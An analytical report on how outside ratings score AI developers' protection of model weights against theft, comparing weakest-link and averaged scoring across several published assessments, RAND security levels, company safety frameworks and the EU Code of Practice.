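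Insurers have studied individual controls by matching customers' answers on questionnaires with their later claims. In 2023, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan reported that companies that hardened their systems, by removing unneeded features and using secure settings, were more than five times less likely to have a cyber incident. Companies that used multifactor authentication were only 1.4 times less likely to have one. Marsh McLennan said this control worked only if a company used it for all remote access, all administrator accounts and all critical data.

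Also in 2023, Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft found a much larger effect for individual accounts, estimating that multifactor authentication reduced an account's risk of compromise by about 99%. The two findings are compatible because a company has many accounts and an attacker may need only one. Suppose criminals have the passwords to 20 of a company's accounts, chosen at random. The chance that at least one of the 20 is unprotected is 88% if the company protects 90% of its accounts, and 18% if it protects 99%. Partial rollout helps, but going from 90% to 99% cuts this risk far more than going from nothing to 90%. With a single stolen password, the risk would fall in direct proportion to coverage.

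The insurance results also have weaknesses. Customers fill in the questionnaires to get cover, so they have a reason to exaggerate, and insurers may refuse companies that lack the basics, which leaves fewer poorly secured companies to compare. Companies that harden their systems probably do other things well too, which may explain some of the fivefold difference. Studying one control at a time also can't show whether the worst gap or the total number of gaps is the better predictor.

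For ordinary crime, the evidence favours measures that combine many indicators, though few studies have compared a weakest-link rating with an average on the same companies. The advantage of the average may depend on the attackers. If one company has one open route into its systems out of ten possible routes, and another has five out of ten, a criminal who tries one route at random and then moves on gets into the first 10% of the time and the second 50% of the time. The share of closed routes therefore predicts the breach rate exactly. An intelligence agency that tries all ten routes gets into both companies.

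Queensland Government warns agencies that even Level 3, the top of the Essential Eight, won't stop adversaries who are willing and able to invest enough time, money and effort. Insurance claims data can also miss attacks by such adversaries, because it records only what victims notice. A criminal who encrypts a company's files has to announce it to collect a ransom, but a state that copies model weights has every reason to hide the theft. If it succeeds, the developer would appear in the data as a company with no losses.

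## How AI developers' weight security is rated now

Outsiders can't count the thefts that an AI developer has prevented or missed, so they mostly rate developers on what the developers publish. Four such ratings include weight security, and all four add up or average their scores, so a serious gap in weight security can't fail a developer by itself. They differ in how many points a developer loses for the gap, and in whether they reward a developer for disclosing its security or for promising to improve it.

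### Three yes-or-no questions

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House between July 2023 and July 2024, including one to protect unreleased model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using only documents the companies had released by the end of 2024. The table shows the answers to the three questions about weights.

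| Company | Secure environment for weights | Insider threat programme | Access limited to staff who need it | Share met | All three met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% | No |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% | No |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% | No |
| The other 11 | No | No | No | 0% | No |

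The 16 companies have eight yeses out of a possible 48. Their average of 17% is the lowest for any of the eight commitments. Under an all-or-nothing rule, every company would fail, and Anthropic would get the same result as a company with no evidence. If one yes were enough, five companies would pass.

Palantir gets three points by default in the detailed results because it isn't known to develop frontier models. The table leaves these points out. Including them would raise the average to 23% and make Palantir the only company to pass the all-or-nothing test. Some of the other companies with a zero also do little model development, so the 11 zeros don't mean that 11 companies are leaving valuable weights unprotected.

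A "no" means that the researchers found insufficient public evidence, so the scores measure disclosure. Nvidia got a zero even though it sells related security services, because it didn't clearly say that it uses them to protect its own models. Anthropic missed the third point because its policy mentioned tools for managing access without specifying that they restrict access to the weights. In May 2025, after the cutoff, Anthropic described the approvals that staff need to access the weights. That would probably have earned the missing point and turned a fail into a pass under the all-or-nothing rule. Readers couldn't tell from the new score how much of the change came from better security rather than a clearer document.

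The answers also involve some judgement. Two researchers scored each question separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the result for a company with two clear yeses would depend on a single judgement.

The three questions on weight security make up 10% of the overall score, so a company with no evidence of weight security could still get 90%. Meta and Amazon each have 20 points out of 30, although Amazon has one point for weight security and Meta has none. Meta has a point that Amazon lacks for supporting AI research on problems such as climate change and cancer, which counts as much as keeping the weights in a secure environment.

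Weakest-link scoring would work badly with public evidence, because an undisclosed control would have the same effect on the rating as an assessor's mistake. If a developer meets all 106 of RAND's controls up to SL3, but each has a 5% chance of being absent from its public documents, the developer has about a 0.4% chance of an SL3 rating.

### Scoring what developers promise

Many AI developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing severe risks from their models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that developers commit to protecting weights from increasingly sophisticated attackers as their models become more dangerous.

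*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, each graded from 0% to 100%. Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so the low scores partly reflect a demanding standard.

Two parts of the score deal directly with weight security. The larger covers whether the developer defines its security measures precisely and shows that they are sufficient. It makes up about 4.4% of the total (35% of half of one quarter). The other covers what security the developer says each level of dangerous capability requires, and makes up about 1.7%. A developer that scored zero on both would lose only about six points out of 100.

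The table shows both parts for six of the developers, along with a combined figure that keeps their relative weights.

| Developer | Security measures described | Required security stated | Weight security combined | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74% | 25% | 60% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 49% | 25% | 42% | 18% |
| Anthropic | 40% | 30% | 37% | 34% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 63% | 36% | 20% |
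| OpenAI | 40% | 5% | 30% | 33% |
| xAI | 0% | 13% | 4% | 16% |

Amazon is far ahead on weight security, but its overall score is little more than half of Anthropic's. Its framework has nearly three pages on security, including specific encryption standards and the use of formal methods (mathematical proofs about a system) to check some protections. xAI wrote only that it had implemented "appropriate information security standards", but its overall score is just two points below Amazon's.

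Points on other criteria can easily make up for missing security. A board committee that oversees risk and a governing body outside the board are each worth 2.5% of the total. A developer that created both could gain five points, more than it would get for a perfect description of its security measures.

These scores rate what developers promise, so Stelling and colleagues warn that a developer with strong security and a short framework may score too low, while one that breaks detailed promises may score too high. They also gave credit for having a process without judging whether it was well designed. Their assessment of Anthropic uses the company's May 2025 policy and doesn't reflect the February 2026 rewrite.

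Averaging is especially questionable when a safety argument needs two protections to hold together. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a 2025 essay, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all say their most powerful models might help extremists create biological weapons. Preventing this requires stopping extremists both from misusing the model through the developer's own service and from stealing the weights.

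Stelling and colleagues scored security and safeguards against misuse separately but gave them equal weight in an average. Amazon scored 74% for security and 25% for safeguards, while OpenAI scored 40% for each. Amazon leads on the average of these two scores, by 49.5% to 40%, but OpenAI leads on the minimum, by 40% to 25%. The minimum is the better measure here because extremists can get the model's help if either protection fails. However, the scores are for written promises, so they are only a rough guide to whether the protections would work.

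### Ratings based on expert judgement

Stein-Perlman (2025) built AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of what AI companies do for safety, from public information. The scorecard groups criteria into categories and weights the criteria and categories by importance and by how much the evidence reveals. Because the overall score is a weighted average, a zero in one category can lower it by no more than that category's weight. Stein-Perlman calls the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and endorses the written comments more than the numbers.

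When the scorecard appeared, one reader asked in the discussion under *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean. In reply to a similar complaint, Stein-Perlman said the numbers conveyed real information and were better than any existing substitute. One of the site's designers said they helped readers find the interesting parts of a large amount of text. That is a reasonable use, but a score of 37% doesn't show what kind of attacker a developer could stop.

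The scorecard was last updated in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), so it is now a historical record. Its scores were 20% for Google DeepMind and 5% for Meta, while Stelling and colleagues gave them 20% and 21%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their narrower focus on written commitments. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring released models, and other ratings also count factors such as safety research.

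The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published the latest edition of its index in July 2026. Seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies, gathered up to 3 June. They gave each company a letter grade in up to six domains, such as risk assessment and information sharing. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. It didn't set how much each of the 37 indicators should count, so one reviewer could treat weak security as disqualifying while another ignored it.

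None of the 37 indicators is specifically about weight security. The institute says it can't assess what companies invest in protecting their weights, because they rarely disclose it. Reviewers can still take security promises into account under "risk treatment", one of four indicators in the safety frameworks domain.

The two rounds of averaging limit how much poor weight security can lower a developer's overall grade. Anthropic has the best overall grade, a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0), and a B- for its safety framework. If every reviewer had failed the whole framework because of poor weight security, Anthropic would have lost the roughly 2.7 points that a B- is worth, and its overall score would have fallen by a sixth of that, to about 2.2. It would still have received a C and ranked above Google DeepMind, which has 2.01.

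A company can therefore top the index in a year when it has several security lapses. Besides the unauthorised use of Mythos, *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed information about that model in March 2026 through a misconfigured website system, and later exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. Neither accident, as reported, gave anyone a copy of the weights, but both are evidence of how carefully the company handles secrets. A reader can't tell from a C+ how much they affected the grade.

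### What developers claim for themselves

Google DeepMind has tied its plans most directly to RAND's levels. Its framework identifies "Critical Capability Levels", points at which a model could cause severe harm without further precautions, and recommends a level of security for each. In the 2025 version that AI Lab Watch discussed in an essay on companies' security plans, the recommended controls were "generally aligned with" RAND levels ranging from SL2 to SL4, with the highest level for models that could do AI research with almost no human involvement.

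These were recommendations for models that reach a certain capability, so they don't show what level of security Google DeepMind had in 2025. The company also wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's framework instead listed safeguards for models with "High" capability and left the security standard for "Critical" capability to be defined later. AI Lab Watch objected that OpenAI didn't say which attackers the High standard should stop. It informally judged that the measures sounded like SL2 or slightly better, but were so vague that it would be hard to tell whether a company met them.

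Stelling and colleagues rated the same kind of material more generously, giving OpenAI 50% for how precisely it defined its security measures. They gave it only 10% for stating what those measures had to achieve. The two assessments are compatible, because a list can name sensible measures without giving a standard for success. An assessor could count how many of the listed measures OpenAI has in place, but couldn't convert that count to an SL rating without deciding which attackers the measures should stop.

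In 2025, Anthropic defined its ASL-3 standard mainly by the attackers it should stop, and excluded many insiders from that group. AI Lab Watch argued that this exclusion also covers many outsiders, since a hacker who takes over an insider's account or computer can use that person's access. If so, excluding insiders also weakens the protection against outside criminals, and an assessor shouldn't treat the two threats as separate.

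Anthropic promised that its next standard, ASL-4, would protect against theft by states, but it had yet to specify the measures. AI Lab Watch considered such a promise not much better than asking for trust. This criticism applies to the 2025 version of the policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised the new version for weakening the company's commitment to pause development, which had been one possible response if its safeguards weren't ready in time.

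All three companies' 2025 policies allowed weaker safeguards if competitors went ahead without equivalent ones. OpenAI attached conditions, including a public announcement and a promise to remain more protective than the competitor. Someone scoring these policies has to decide how much credit to give a promise of SL4 that may lapse in that situation. Stelling and colleagues took one possible approach, giving discretionary wording such as "we may consider" lower scores but still partial credit.

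### What "generally aligned" permits

"Generally aligned with SL3" could refer to RAND's security goal or to its list of controls. Google DeepMind applied the phrase to "security controls and detections", which suggests that it refers to the list. The word "generally" implies that some controls may be missing or different, but it doesn't specify how many or which ones.

RAND lists 106 controls up to SL3, with 26 at SL1, 40 at SL2 and 40 at SL3. For each scoring rule, the table shows how many of these controls a developer could lack and still be "generally aligned" with SL3, if that phrase meant passing under the rule.

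| Rule | Gaps allowed |
|---|---|
| Weakest link | None |
| At least 95% of all 106 controls | Five, at any level |
| At least 95% at each level | One at SL1, two at SL2 and two at SL3 |
| At least 90% of all 106 controls | Ten, at any level |
| Highest control | 105, as long as one SL3 control is in place |

The weakest-link rule makes "generally" redundant, so it is unlikely to be what Google DeepMind meant. The highest-control rule makes the claim almost worthless. The percentages in between are more plausible, but they allow very different kinds of security. With a mark of 90%, the developer could lack ten of the 40 controls that separate SL3 from SL2, and so have only three quarters of what SL3 adds. Or it could fail to track copies of the weights, which might leave an attack route completely open.

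The phrase also doesn't settle whether substitutes for listed controls count. A developer might replace a listed control with one that is just as good, which RAND's remarks seem to allow, or with a cheaper one that it considers close enough. Australia's results with and without compensating controls suggest that the answer matters, and Australia's published rules at least require compensating controls to provide equivalent protection.

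Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 75% for stating the required security in words and 50% for stating it in measurable terms, largely because it refers to RAND's levels. No developer scored higher on measurable terms. AI Lab Watch found no details or other reasons to consider the same plans credible. Readers learn more from a named RAND level than from a promise of "appropriate" security, because they can look up the attackers and controls that the level covers. But the claim is testable only if the developer also says which controls it has left out and what it uses instead.

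The wording of a developer's framework can also matter legally. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own published framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Omitting one control would break a promise to implement every SL3 control, but a developer that had promised only general alignment with SL3 could dispute at length whether the omission was a violation.

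The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is clearer about equivalents. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories set a security goal by naming the attackers they intend to stop, who must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The Code then lists measures, each with an objective. For example, one objective is that a signatory can account for every copy of its unreleased weights, and the listed measure is a secure register of the devices and locations that hold them.

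A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It could replace the register with automatic searches that reliably find every copy, but it couldn't stop tracking copies and install stronger door locks to compensate. This is close to a weakest-link rule applied to objectives instead of controls. A developer doesn't fail for solving a problem in an unusual way, but strength in one area still can't offset a gap in another.

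The Code doesn't produce a rating, however, and two signatories that name different attackers can both comply. Someone still has to judge whether a substitute achieves its objective. Signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, which can then ask about details the public never sees. In the Future of Life Institute's index, signing the Code counts towards a company's grade for information sharing, whatever security goal the company chose.

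### The case against publishing every control

Developers have a good reason not to publish which controls they lack, since a thief could use the list. Wang and colleagues accept that full transparency could make weights less secure, and that companies sometimes can't release information they share with governments or other companies. Ratings based on public documents can also miss real work. When SaferAI, the group behind the study by Stelling and colleagues, published ratings in 2025, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that recent reports didn't take all of the company's safety efforts into account. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said Google did good safety research but scored comparatively low because its policies contained few firm commitments.

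The security argument against disclosure is strongest for gaps and for exact settings, such as the limit on outgoing data. It is weaker for controls that are in place and don't depend on secrecy. Amazon named its encryption standards in a public framework, and a thief who knows that the weights have 256-bit encryption still can't break it. Wang and colleagues note that at least one company had disclosed evidence for each of their three questions about weight security, which suggests that the others could say more without helping thieves much.

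Attackers can also learn much more from a weakest-link rating than from an aggregate score such as 87%. If an assessor announces that a developer is at SL1 under the weakest-link rule, attackers learn that the developer lacks at least one SL2 control and that it may be worth looking for the gap. Developers therefore have a better security reason to keep a poor weakest-link rating private than a poor average, although customers and governments would most want to know the weakest-link rating.

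An independent assessor could check the controls in private and publish only the result. Stelling and colleagues allow for this in their scoring, where a strong process for outside verification can earn a developer full marks for security measures even if its own description of them would earn less. No developer has benefited yet, since the highest score for outside verification is 25%, shared by Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's framework referred to planned independent audits, and OpenAI's called for independent security audits of models with High capability.

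OpenAI also said that it would summarise audit findings publicly. AI Lab Watch doubted this because, in its view, the company had ignored similar commitments before. A summary would be useful for rating weight security only if it identified the list of controls and the scoring rule, and gave the number of gaps at each level. None of that requires the auditor to reveal where the gaps are.

Private checks could also help developers that want to show they are secure. AI Lab Watch notes that a company currently can't prove its level of security, so each developer may suspect its competitors of neglecting theirs. That suspicion gives all of them a reason to spend less on security that slows them down.

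### RAND levels assigned from outside

None of the four ratings assigns a RAND level to any developer, but critics have offered informal estimates. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most AI labs at "Security Level 2-3". It argues that they need SL5 to stop the most capable states, and that reaching it could take five years of research and development. The summary of that argument doesn't list which controls the labs meet or explain how to combine them into a level.

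Without a scoring rule, a rating of "2-3" can describe very different developers. One lab with this rating might meet all 66 controls up to SL2 and some of the 40 that SL3 adds, so its weakest-link rating would be SL2. Another might meet 60 of the 66 and 35 of the 40. That is about 90% of the controls up to SL3, but if any of the six lower-level controls it lacks is at SL1, it gets no level under the weakest-link rule.
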